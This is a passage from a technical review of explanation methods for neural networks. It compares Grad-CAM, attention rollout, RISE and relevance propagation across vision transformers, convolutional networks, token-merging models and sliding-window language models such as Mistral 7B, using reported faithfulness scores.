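They explained ViT-Tiny with rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM. Each test used 198 wafers per trained model, balanced across the classes, and removed or added pixels in 20 steps. Removed pixels were set to zero, the value for the empty background around a wafer.

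| Model and method | Macro F1 | Deletion | Insertion | Deletion, random order | Deletion, RISE | Deletion, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 + CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

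(Macro F1 measures classification and counts all classes equally. The first three columns of numbers average the three training runs, and the last three come from one run per model.)

ViT-Tiny was the worst classifier but had by far the best explanation scores. It led on insertion as well as deletion, so the sharpness of its maps can't be the whole reason. Its weaker classification can't be the whole reason either, because on the 140 wafers that all four models classified correctly, its deletion score was still better than Swin's (0.216 versus 0.452).

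The random-order column is the strongest evidence against Grad-CAM, because deleting pixels at random worked about as well as following the heatmaps of the two convolutional networks. Swin's heatmap was only slightly better than random order, with 0.440 against 0.475 in the run where Jia and colleagues compared them. The convolutional networks' heatmaps looked smooth and plausible, but most showed a blob in nearly the same part of the wafer whatever the defect was.

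### Does the model's readout decide which method fits?

Jia and colleagues explain the ranking with their native-readout hypothesis. A model's readout is the form in which its final representation reaches the classifier, such as a class token or a spatial grid. The hypothesis is that an explanation is less faithful the further its method is from the mechanism that produces the model's decision. Rollout is close because it uses the matrices that carry information to the class token. Grad-CAM is further away because it reconstructs importance from gradients, and it also works on a coarser grid.

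The paper included Swin to test this idea against a simpler one, that transformers are just easier to explain than convolutional networks. Swin is a transformer but ends in a spatial grid, and its score of 0.432 is closer to those of the convolutional networks than to ViT-Tiny's. The paper concludes that the readout matters more than the model family. The comparison doesn't establish this, because rollout was not run on Swin. All three models with poor scores were explained with Grad-CAM, so the explanation method alone could account for the result.

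Their first control supports that suspicion. RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the two tests, treats the model as a black box. It draws a small random grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens some regions. The model classifies the darkened image, and the procedure repeats with thousands of other masks. The score of a pixel p is

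S(p) = E[f(I ⊙ M) | M(p) = 1]

where I is the image, M a random mask, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, and f the probability of the class. In words, it is the average probability over the runs in which that pixel stayed visible. With 4,000 masks of 8 by 8 cells, RISE brought all four models to deletion scores of about 0.1.

So Swin's predictions depended on a small set of pixels, which RISE could find from outside the network even though the final 2 by 2 map could not. RISE has an advantage in the deletion test, because it measures the effect of setting pixels to zero, which is also how the test deletes them. It also needs 4,000 runs of the model per image, while rollout needs one.

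The second control was the blurred deletion test mentioned earlier, in which ResNet18 came first and ViT-Tiny and Swin came last. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact cluster of failed chips leaves enough of it for the model to recognize, which penalizes a map that found the cluster precisely. Petsiuk and colleagues had already found in 2018 that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used constant values for deletion. Zero is therefore the better choice here, but it isn't neutral, because zeros in the middle of a wafer form patterns that were absent from the models' training data.

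The results by class suggest that Swin's coarse grid contributes to its poor score. For a defect in the centre, which touches all four of Swin's cells, the deletion score was 0.411 for Swin and 0.073 for ViT-Tiny. For a ring at the edge, the scores were 0.553 and 0.094. When the defect covered almost the whole wafer, leaving little to locate, the scores were almost equal, at 0.190 and 0.189.

Jia and colleagues tried to test this by applying Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny, which keeps its 16 by 16 grid of patches to the end. It scored 0.492, no better than a random order, and they concluded that a fine grid alone gives no advantage. But the map in their published example is blank. One likely reason is that the classifier uses only the class token, so the final patch vectors cannot affect its output and their gradients are zero. A blank map doesn't rank the pixels, so this control is poor evidence about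 grids. A more useful comparison is between two attention maps on that same grid. The class token's attention in the last layer alone scored 0.367, against 0.211 for rollout through all twelve layers, so resolution is only part of the explanation.

The order was nearly reversed on a second dataset, 256-pixel photographs of industrial products, tested with pretrained models and one seed. ResNet18 scored 0.413, Swin 0.509, DenseNet121 0.671 and ViT-Tiny 0.770. Grad-CAM now beat RISE on all three models with spatial grids. Swin's final grid has 8 by 8 cells at this image size, which may have helped, but the task, the pretraining and the kind of image had changed too. ViT-Tiny's maps overlapped best with the true defects but scored worst on deletion, so they were better at locating the defect than at showing what the model used.

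The audit compares pairs of a model and an explanation method, and only the comparison using RISE holds the method constant. With RISE, the differences between architectures on the wafers almost disappear, so there is little reason to call Swin or the convolutional networks inherently less explainable. A test that isolates resolution would keep the model and method fixed and change only the grid, for example by taking Grad-CAM from an earlier stage of Swin. Jia and colleagues propose a similar test using a ViT with larger patches.

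### Tokens that disappear while the model runs

Swin lowers its resolution at the same points for every image. Token pruning and token merging lower it in places that depend on the image, and engineers can often add them to a trained model without retraining it.

Pruning discards tokens. A common rule ranks the patches by how much attention the class token gives them and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Some versions drop the rest completely. *Prune-and-Merge* (Vatsal, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) instead combines them into a single token, the attention-weighted sum of their vectors, which preserves some of the background.

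Merging averages tokens that resemble each other. In the widely used method ToMe, which Vatsal and colleagues apply after pruning, the layer splits its tokens into two sets and links each token in the first set to the most similar one in the second. It then merges the pairs with the strongest links. If x_i and x_j are the two vectors and s_i and s_j the numbers of original patches they already represent, the new vector is

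x = (s_i x_i + s_j x_j) / (s_i + s_j)

Later layers add log s to each token's attention score before the softmax, where s is the number of patches merged into that token. This gives a merged token the same total weight as s identical copies would have.

This averaging is easier to trace than Swin's patch merging because each token's share of the result is known. When a token representing three patches merges with a single patch, it supplies exactly three quarters of the result. An investigator could put these shares in a rectangular matrix, which rollout lacks at Swin's merges, and continue the multiplication.

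Mapping merged tokens back to their original positions requires a record that the model doesn't need for its own arithmetic. The number s is the count of patches in a token, but it doesn't identify them. *MergeTok* (2026), which merges tokens to compress and rebuild images, keeps a source map, a list that gives each original position the number of its merged token. With five patches and the source map (1, 1, 2, 1, 2), token 1 is the average of patches 1, 2 and 4. To restore the original layout, the method copies token 1 to those three positions. When several layers merge in turn, recovering the original positions requires chaining their maps.

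Even a complete source map can't undo the averaging. If a heatmap gives token 1 a score of 0.6, one can colour all three of its patches at 0.6 or give each 0.2. Neither shows whether patch 4 was responsible for the whole score. Grad-CAM's enlarged cells lose the same detail, but here the merged patches form irregular groups and may lie far apart.

If a model prunes a patch before layer 6, that patch has already passed information to other tokens in the first five layers, so leaving it blank in the heatmap would understate its influence. The heatmap also needs the original positions of the surviving patches. *Grounding-Aware Token Pruning* (2025) found that the model needs them too. When standard pruning renumbers the remaining tokens in models that combine images and text, the models become much worse at locating an object from a description. Restoring the original position numbers addressed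 this problem without extra computation.

A classifier can discard patches because its output comes from the class token. Szczepanski, Poreba and Haroun (2025), in *Where Do Tokens Go?*, point out that this doesn't work for segmentation, where every pixel needs a label. They merge similar neighbouring patches before the transformer, which cuts the number of tokens by a factor of 2.5. They also stop processing tokens once their labels are certain. Up to 40 per cent of tokens stop before the last layer, but each keeps its place in the image. A heatmap also needs a value for every pixel, so reduction methods built for segmentation should suit it better than those built for classification.

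### Measured effects on explanations

Most studies of token reduction measure accuracy and speed, and there is less evidence on what happens to spatial structure. Some of it comes from examining which patches merge. *Video, How Do Your Tokens Merge?* (2025) found that tokens merge by appearance rather than meaning. In one clip, the shaded underside of a towel stayed separate from the rest because it was darker, and a plate that left the view and returned was represented by two different tokens. *ToSA* (2025) adds spatial information to the matching and shows more coherent groups when only 16 tokens remain, but it supports this with selected pictures and doesn't measure coherence.

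A model's output can depend on which patches share a token. In an example from *Find the Fungible* (2026), a visual question-answering model answered "Blue" whether two people had separate tokens or shared one. When the shared token also included a snowboard, the answer became "White". A heatmap of the original model would not explain this new answer.

The groups are also unstable. In *Why Training-Free Token Reduction Collapses*, Yang (2026) ranked all pairs of patches by similarity in a clean image and in a corrupted copy. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.88 in the early layers of one vision transformer and 0.27 in the deep layers. A little noise can therefore produce quite different groups late in the network. A heatmap drawn from those groups would change shape too, though this is an inference, since Yang did not measure heatmaps. Scoring tokens individually instead of in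 pairs raised the correlation in deep layers only to between 0.37 and 0.48.

Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, come closest to measuring explanations directly. They removed about 90 per cent of the patch tokens at a chosen layer, repeated this with 1,000 random selections per image, and scored each token by how much higher the class probability was when that token was kept. The method resembles RISE but removes tokens inside the network. For seven of eight models, maps from early and late removal agreed well, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.91, and most of the impact fell on the object. For the eighth, SigLIP 2, the correlation was 0.28, and the impact was spread almost evenly over object and background.

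Wyatt and colleagues traced the failure to sink tokens, which have unusually large vectors and hold information about the whole image. Most models form them on the class token or on other extra tokens that pruning always keeps. SigLIP 2 has no such tokens and forms its sinks on background patches. When the researchers protected the five patch tokens with the largest vectors, out of 441, from removal at the seventh of twelve layers, the share of predictions that survived rose from 8.7 to 36.6 per cent, and the impact outside the object's box fell by 62 per cent. Protecting five random tokens made little difference.

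Every heatmap in this section depends on a link between each token and its place in the picture, and a sink token breaks that link. Its patch may show an empty corner of sky while its vector holds information about the whole scene. Wyatt and colleagues removed tokens at random and didn't test the pruning methods that engineers use, which often keep sinks because they attract so much attention. Keeping sinks protects the prediction, but anyone who treats the surviving patches as an explanation would count the corner of sky as evidence.

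## Can a prediction be traced back exactly through windows and merged patches?

Attention rollout stops at Swin's merges because no attention matrix records how much each neighbouring token contributed to the merged one. An investigator can calculate these shares from the learned merging matrix and the vectors it multiplies. Relevance propagation does this kind of calculation for every layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it to split an image classifier's prediction into one contribution per pixel.

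### Passing the score backward

The calculation begins with the score of one class before the softmax, say 8, and treats all of it as relevance. The method then moves backward through the network, dividing the relevance of each number among the numbers that produced it. Conservation requires the total to stay at 8 in every layer, so the relevance scores of the pixels add up to the class score. The values in a Grad-CAM heatmap rank the cells, but their sum has no particular meaning.

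A linear layer multiplies its inputs a_i by weights w_ij and sums the products to get each output z_j. The basic rule divides the relevance R_j of an output in proportion to those products:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) R_j

For each output, the fractions a_i w_ij / z_j sum to one, so the total doesn't change. (Many layers also add a constant called a bias. It takes a share of its own, which never reaches the inputs.)

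In a linear network without biases, multiplying each input by its gradient gives the same result and takes only a single backward pass. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* that this shortcut breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer, the attention heads and the normalization layers. The failure is worst in normalization. For example, the vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1, −1). Doubling the vector to (6, 2) also gives (1, −1), because the standard deviation doubles too. Gradient times input, summed over the vector, measures how fast the output changes as the whole vector is scaled up. Here the output doesn't change, so the relevance sums to zero. Real layers add a tiny constant ε to the variance, so the fraction of relevance that survives is ε/(ε + variance),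 or about a millionth when ε is 10⁻⁶ and the variance is 1.

Ali and colleagues restore the total relevance by treating the standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. Doubling the vector then doubles the output, so the relevance passes through. They also treat the attention weights as constants, which turns each head into a weighted sum of values. The model's predictions stay the same because only the explanation uses these constants.

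In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) also pass relevance through the attention weights. Their rule splits relevance evenly between each weight and the value it multiplies, then sends the weight's half back through the softmax. Some of that half goes to a hidden constant and never reaches the input. They argue that this loss is justified because a softmax given only zeros still outputs 1/N for each of N tokens, so part of its output doesn't come from its input.

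Researchers still disagree about whether to hold the weights constant. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, the AttnLRP rule kept 0.29 of the relevance, while constant weights kept 0.82. But on a plain ViT, the AttnLRP rule raised the share of maps whose highest point fell on the object from 0.70 to 0.90. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) supports constant weights for the language model BERT, where they agree better with tests that remove one token at a time.

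Holding the attention weights constant also narrows what the explanation covers. The queries and keys get no relevance, so the result describes what information the heads moved, given the attention pattern, but doesn't credit the tokens that produced the pattern. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Revisiting LRP* that existing versions of LRP for transformers overlook positional encoding entirely, and that this too violates conservation. Swin adds position information to the attention scores, so a method that holds the weights constant can't assign it any relevance.

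### Windows, shifts and merges as simple operations

AttnLRP has no rules for the operations that make a model hierarchical. HiLRP, the method of Nishankar and colleagues, supplies them by sorting all the operations of current vision transformers into four types:

| Type | Examples | What happens to relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Query, key and value matrices; patch merging; pooling | Divided in proportion to the contributions |
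| Bilinear mixing (two factors that both depend on the input) | Attention weights times values | One factor held constant, so all of it goes to the other |
| Normalization or gating | Softmax; layer normalization | The divisor or gate held constant |
| Reindexing | Window partitions; shifts; splitting into heads | Copied to the original position |

If each step preserves the total, any chain of such steps does too. A new architecture built from these four types, in any arrangement, therefore needs no new rule.

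Window partitions and shifts belong to the last type because they only change where a vector is stored. In the earlier eight-token row, rolling the row by two positions moves token 3 to position 1. If it has a relevance of 0.7 there, the backward pass returns 0.7 to position 3. A shift written as a matrix has a single 1 in every row and zeros elsewhere, so each output has exactly one input and its relevance doesn't need to be divided. The window restriction needs no rule either, since a token outside the window contributes nothing to the sum and receives no relevance.

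Patch merging combines vectors, so tracing a prediction back through it requires a rule. Merging concatenates four vectors, which is reindexing, and then multiplies the result by the merging matrix, which is a linear map. Swin normalizes the concatenated vector between these two steps, and that normalization falls under the third type. Nishankar and colleagues show that the shortened keys and values in models such as PVT have the same form, so the same rule covers them.

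The rule they give for merging counts only positive weights. Suppose each of the four tokens holds a single number, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the merging weights are 0.5, 1, −1 and 1. The products are 1, 1, −1 and 0, so the merged token has the value 1. Suppose also that later layers have assigned it a relevance of 4. Four ways of dividing it are possible:

| Token | Activation | Weight | Positive weights only | Plain proportional rule | Compromise (γ = 0.25) | Equal split |
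|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −2.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The equal split, which Nguyen and colleagues used to carry rollout across Swin's merges, gives token 4 a quarter of the credit although it contributed nothing. The other three rules give token 4 no credit, but they differ on token 3, which lowered the output. The positive rule ignores token 3, and the plain rule counts it as evidence against the output.

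All four columns sum to 4 (apart from rounding), so we can't use conservation to decide which is right. The plain rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel, although it looks the most natural. With contributions of 1, 1 and −1.9, the output is 0.1 and the shares are 40, 40 and −76. The running version of HiLRP therefore uses the compromise, which multiplies every positive weight by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. At γ = 0 it equals the plain rule, and as γ grows it approaches the positive rule.

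Nishankar and colleagues checked conservation in reference code for seven kinds of attention, and the totals agreed to within about 10⁻¹¹. They also shifted images by whole windows and reran Swin-T. The relevance maps shifted with the images, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. Some difference is expected because the windows stay fixed to the frame, so the network's computation changes slightly.

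*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) had already broken networks into simple operations. Its rules for 47 basic operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps in 15 models for images, text and sound, though none of these was a windowed vision model. The paper also handles reshaping as HiLRP does, by reusing the software's ordinary gradient functions.

To save memory, that software stores only the values it needs to compute gradients. The gradient of a + b is 1 for both inputs regardless of their size, so the software doesn't keep a and b, but a rule that splits relevance between inputs according to their size needs both. Lee and Millan Arias postpone the split until the backward pass reaches stored values from which they can recompute the missing ones. Discarding a and b doesn't change the function the network computes, and recomputing them recovered the trace. On a plain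 ViT, this method matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score and ran faster, at 9.7 images a second against 6.0, but used about two thirds more memory.

### Relevance that vanishes without an error message

When a rule is missing, the software keeps running but falls back on ordinary gradients, and an untreated normalization layer then removes nearly all the relevance. Nishankar and colleagues measured this effect by running AttnLRP on five hierarchical models without adding rules for their special operations. They divided the total relevance near the input by the class score, so perfect conservation would give 1. They also used the Pointing Game, which counts how often a map's highest point falls on the object.

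| Model | AttnLRP, total relevance | AttnLRP, Pointing Game | HiLRP, total relevance | HiLRP, Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The AttnLRP maps summed to zero on four models and to three times the score on Swin-B, yet they still located the objects. A map can sum to zero and still have its highest value in the right place, as when the object's cell is 5 and the other two are −2 and −3. On Swin-B, the invalid AttnLRP maps did slightly better in the Pointing Game than HiLRP's maps. Judging the maps by eye, or by whether they found the object, would therefore not have revealed the problem.

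The fault was partly in the code, because the library that supplied the models defines its own variant of layer normalization, and a correction attached to the standard version doesn't apply to it. HiLRP attaches its rules to each variant by name and stops if any normalization layer runs without a rule. Rules for basic operations, such as those used by Lee and Millan Arias, should be less prone to this problem, because a renamed layer still performs the same arithmetic.

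The comparison is less fair to AttnLRP than it may look, since Achtibat and colleagues designed it for flat transformers and never proposed this extension. HiLRP's totals are also far from 1. A total of 0.13 is too small by a factor of nearly eight, a proportionally larger error than Swin-B's excess of 3.08. But HiLRP avoids the complete loss of relevance that occurred with AttnLRP on the other four models.

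### Grad-CAM and linear attention

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 existing methods on ten architectures. They left two convolutional networks out of the HiLRP runs and used them to check the older methods. Each Pointing Game score comes from 100 photographs. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Model | Type of attention | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | HiLRP |
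|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Global | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| DeiT-B | Global | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Swin-B | Shifted windows | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2-b2 | Shortened keys and values | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| MaxViT-S | Multi-axis | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Separable, with convolutions | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

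Grad-CAM did worst on the two models with linear attention, and on EfficientViT-B2 it scored below the 0.61 expected from a random point. Linear attention removes the softmax so that the network can multiply in an order that takes fewer operations. Standard attention first computes QKᵀ, a table of all token pairs. Linear attention applies a simple function φ to the queries and keys separately and computes φ(K)ᵀV first, a table whose size depends on the length of the vectors and not on the number of tokens. It then multiplies each transformed query by this table and rescales the result by a division. With 1,000 tokens and heads of 32 numbers, the two large multiplications take about 64 million operations in the first order and about 2 million in the second.

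According to Nishankar and colleagues, linear attention leaves Grad-CAM without the final spatial map it depends on. But the network still produces one vector per token, and Grad-CAM did return a map, which was nearly uniform in their published example. Their results are consistent with spatial information becoming less usable in the final grid, but the researchers didn't isolate the cause. EfficientViT also differs from Swin in its convolutions and normalization, and nobody has repeated the test with standard attention in place of EfficientViT's linear attention.

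Grad-CAM's failure on this model is still well supported. On 1,000 images, HiLRP scored 0.936 (95 per cent interval 0.921 to 0.950) and Grad-CAM 0.518 (0.486 to 0.549). HiLRP succeeded on 437 images where Grad-CAM failed, and the reverse happened on 19. On a second collection of 1,000 photographs, HiLRP scored 0.820 and Grad-CAM 0.582. Grad-CAM's maps also failed to distinguish between classes. On EfficientViT-B2, the map for the least likely class correlated positively with the map for the predicted class and put more weight on the object.

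The high scores mean less because most of the photographs show one large object near the middle, which is easy to locate. A fixed blob in the centre of the frame, drawn without using the model or the image, scored 1.00 in the Pointing Game, the same as Grad-CAM on Swin. Grad-CAM's smooth maps often resemble this blob, and on Swin their correlation with it was 0.72.

A better measure takes the share of positive relevance inside the object's box and subtracts the share of the image that the box covers, so a uniform map scores zero. The central blob scored 0.137. HiLRP beat the blob on all four models tested, scoring between 0.159 and 0.211, while Grad-CAM ranged from −0.049 on EfficientViT-B2 to 0.217 on MobileViT-v2. On Swin, Grad-CAM scored higher than HiLRP, with 0.179 against 0.159. HiLRP is therefore the safer choice for explaining many different architectures, but these results don't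 support choosing it to locate objects in Swin.

### Tests of what the model relied on

A map can highlight the object and still misrepresent what the model used. A common test for this, Faithfulness Correlation, masks random sets of pixels and checks whether masking sets with more attribution causes larger drops in the class score. In this benchmark, the test could hardly separate good methods from bad ones. None of the 118 pairings of a model and a method for which it was defined had an average correlation further from zero than 0.085, while the scores for single images typically varied by 0.23.

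Nishankar and colleagues explain this by the models' robustness. If hiding a set of pixels barely changes the output, there is little variation for any attribution to predict, and the small changes are mostly noise. Their claim that every average is indistinguishable from noise is a little too strong, because averaging over 100 images reduces a spread of 0.23 to an uncertainty of about 0.02 in the average. Some of the averages may really differ from zero, but correlations this weak are a poor basis for choosing a method.

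They used Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure the average effect of adding one part to different combinations of the others. Suppose an image has two segments, and the class score is 0 with both hidden, 2 with only segment A visible, 1 with only B and 5 with both. Adding A raises the score by 2 if it comes first and by 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. Adding B raises the score by 1 or 3, so its value is 2. The two values sum to 5, the score with both segments visible.

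The researchers divided each of 50 photographs into about 24 segments and estimated how much each segment contributed to the prediction by replacing hidden segments with a blurred copy. They sampled 64 orders for hiding the segments because there are far too many to try them all. They then measured the rank correlation between these estimates and each method's map. On EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.077 for Grad-CAM. The uncertainty is about ±0.06, so the gap is much too large to be chance. On Swin, HiLRP had no advantage over Grad-CAM beyond the noise.

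Sampling more orders would hardly help, since HiLRP's agreement in a separate check on Swin-T was 0.627 with 64 orders and 0.631 with 128. More images would narrow the uncertainty, which is currently so wide that only the largest differences between methods are clear. Like Faithfulness Correlation, Shapley values depend on hiding parts of the image. Hiding whole segments removes more evidence than hiding scattered pixels, but the blurred copies may still leave some of it visible, and the choice of segments affects the result.

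Other tests on EfficientViT-B2 gave mixed results. With only the top-ranked fifth of the pixels kept, the model lost 88.5 per cent of its confidence using HiLRP's ranking and 61.5 per cent using Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM also scored better on the insertion test, by 0.637 to 0.330, but HiLRP scored better on the deletion test, by 0.275 to 0.568 (lower is better). The split may arise because spread-out maps tend to score better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion. On this model, Grad-CAM's map is a smooth patch and HiLRP's is a scatter of pixels.

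Nishankar and colleagues suggest that a connected region gives the model an input more like a normal photograph than scattered pixels do, though they haven't tested this. They set these tests aside because Grad-CAM failed on the other measures. That is reasonable for judging how well a method locates the object, but the first result is still a problem for HiLRP, because the pixels it ranked highest were not enough to keep the prediction.

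### How much of the prediction reaches the pixels

In theory, every step of HiLRP conserves relevance, apart from the effects of biases and the small constants that prevent division by zero. In the trained models, the relevance that reaches the pixels adds up to between 13 and 77 per cent of the class score. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the deviation to the compromise rule used in the first convolutions, which turn pixels into tokens. Close to the output, the totals for Swin-B and PVT-v2 stay within about 1 per cent of the class score. The trace through Swin's windows and merges is therefore much closer to exact than the final step to the pixels, so a token-level map is better for readers who need a faithful total.

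In a hierarchical model, the same backward pass also yields a relevance map at every stage, from the 56 by 56 grid of tokens to the final 7 by 7. In the published examples, the early maps follow edges and the later ones concentrate on the object. A similar calculation took 197 milliseconds on a plain ViT, compared with 21 milliseconds for Grad-CAM and about 2,460 for RISE with 2,000 masks.

The parameter γ has no value that follows from the theory. On Swin-B, lowering it from 0.25 to 0 left the total near the output at 1.00 but reduced the Pointing Game score from 0.99 to 0.66. Conservation and a useful map are thus separate achievements, and the researchers chose γ by looking at the maps' ability to find objects. On EfficientViT-B2, γ affects the total as well:

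| γ | Total near the output (ideal 1.00) | Pointing Game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 8.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 4.35 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.96 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If γ = 0.25 is used throughout this model, the relevance at the pixels falls to zero, so the convolutions need γ = 0.05 instead. HiLRP's advantage over Grad-CAM is clearest on this model, where its conservation of relevance is least reliable.

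Randomizing the weights gives some evidence of what the maps depend on. When the researchers randomized only Swin-B's classifier, the signs of the relevance scores were scrambled, but their sizes hardly changed (a correlation of 0.99 with the original map). As they randomized more layers, the correlation of the sizes fell to 0.20, so the map depends on what the model learned. In another test, they explained the predicted class and the least likely class of the same image, and the two maps were near mirror images, with a correlation of −0.988. They treat this reversal as a successful prediction of the method, but it is a fairly weak one, because if the least likely class has a negative score, a map that sums to that score must be negative overall. The mirroring also means that, on Swin, explaining a second class adds little information about which pixels matter.

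Some models fall outside the four types. MobileViT-v2 subtracts an average over the whole spatial map, so every location depends on every other. HiLRP's totals for this model were negative and unstable, and Nishankar and colleagues excluded it from their claims about conservation.

They also leave out state-space models, which replace attention with a summary of the tokens read so far. These models are fast on long inputs because they update the summary once per token instead of comparing every pair of tokens. At step t, the summary becomes h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t, where x_t is the new token and the matrices A_t and B_t depend on the input.

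HiLRP has no rule for this update, but *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) had already provided one for Mamba, a widely used model of this kind. The rule holds A_t and B_t constant in the backward pass, much as Ali and colleagues do with attention weights, which makes the update linear. Mamba also multiplies two signals that both depend on the input. Plain gradients would count the relevance of their product twice, so the method treats half of the product as constant. In tests on a language model and on Vision Mamba, an image model, the total relevance came much closer to the output than with plain gradients, and the remaining error came from biases. Adding this rule to HiLRP's four looks feasible, but no one has yet tested the combination.

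## Where does information go when a language model reads through a sliding window?

Unlike Mamba, many language models keep attention, but they save computation by letting each token attend only to the most recent ones. In sliding-window attention with a window of W tokens, a token attends to itself and the W − 1 tokens before it. Each token therefore has its own window, whereas Swin's windows have fixed borders. Tokens also aren't merged between layers as they are in Swin, so the attention matrices have the same size in every layer.

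A sliding window mainly saves memory. A model that generates text caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. With full attention the cache grows with the text, but with a window of W tokens the model needs only the last W entries. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens. The model stores the keys and values for position i in slot i mod W of the cache, overwriting those from W positions earlier. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) measured this cache in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* and found that it grew to 512 MiB and stayed there up to 64,000 tokens.

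A token that has left the window can still affect the output, because later tokens may have taken up information from it while it was in the window. To explain an answer, an investigator then has to find out which later tokens carry that information.

### The maximum reach

In one layer, information can move forward by at most W − 1 positions. The next layer can move it by the same distance again, because its inputs are vectors that already hold information from earlier tokens. If R_l is the greatest distance that information can have travelled after l layers, then

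R₀ = 0 and R_{l+1} = R_l + (W − 1), so R_L = L(W − 1)

For Mistral 7B this gives 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens. Jiang and colleagues count W positions per layer instead of W − 1 and get 131,072, a negligible difference.

DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box* that the formula describes possible dependence and doesn't guarantee that any useful information reaches the output. It guarantees only that a token further back than L(W − 1) cannot have influenced the output, which is seldom much help. Mistral 7B, for example, has a listed context length of 8,192 tokens, and by the third layer the last token can have received information from all of them.

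### Counting the paths

For example, in a model with three layers and a window of W = 3, each layer can move information forward by 0, 1 or 2 positions, where 0 means the information stays where it is. A path from a source token to the last token is a choice of one move per layer, and the moves must add up to the distance between the two tokens.

For a source three positions back, full attention allows ten paths. Three cover the whole distance in a single layer, six combine moves of 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and one moves one position in each layer. The window doesn't allow a move of 3, so it removes the first three paths and leaves the other seven.

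| Distance to the source | Paths, full attention | Paths, window of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 |
| 5 | 21 | 3 |
| 6 | 28 | 1 |
| 7 | 36 | 0 |

The window leaves fewer paths between the source and the last token, but it makes their connection harder to see. With full attention, the last token's row in each of the three attention matrices has an entry for the source, but the window sets all three entries to zero. Every remaining path passes through one or both of the tokens in between, and the weights on those tokens look like ordinary attention to nearby text.

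Without merging, the matrices can be multiplied, so attention rollout can add up the seven paths, but depth causes a problem. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also treats attention as paths through a graph, and proves that with a sliding window, information converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added. The first token can attend only to itself, so any path traced back to it stays there. A smaller window slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it.

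### How much influence survives the trip

A path between two tokens may carry little information. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful range is roughly proportional to the window size W and doesn't grow to L times W over L layers, because averaging dilutes the information and the residual connections favour each token's own vector.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LT2*, use a simple model of how information moves through a sliding window. In each layer, a token keeps a share α of its own vector and takes the rest evenly from its window. Information from several windows back needs several attention steps to reach a token, and each step multiplies its remaining influence by 1 − α. With α = 0.95, the influence falls to about 1 per cent at 1.5 windows back.

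Deng and colleagues conclude that this horizon is the same at any depth, which seems too strong. A deeper network has more layers in which the steps can happen, and the average distance travelled in their own model, L(1 − α)(W − 1)/2, grows with L. For 32 layers and Mistral's window, however, that average is only about 3,300 tokens, less than one window and a fortieth of the maximum reach. The larger weakness is that their model assumes even attention. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token, as the induction heads do, so the model describes only what happens by default, and a network may have learned to pass particular information on.

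Kannekanti and colleagues tested Mistral 7B by hiding a five-digit key in repetitive filler text and asking for it at the end of the prompt. The model found the key in all 72 trials where it lay within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 where it lay 4,098 or more tokens away. Counting their other tests, the model failed all 92 trials with the key outside the window, although the key was always well within the theoretical reach.

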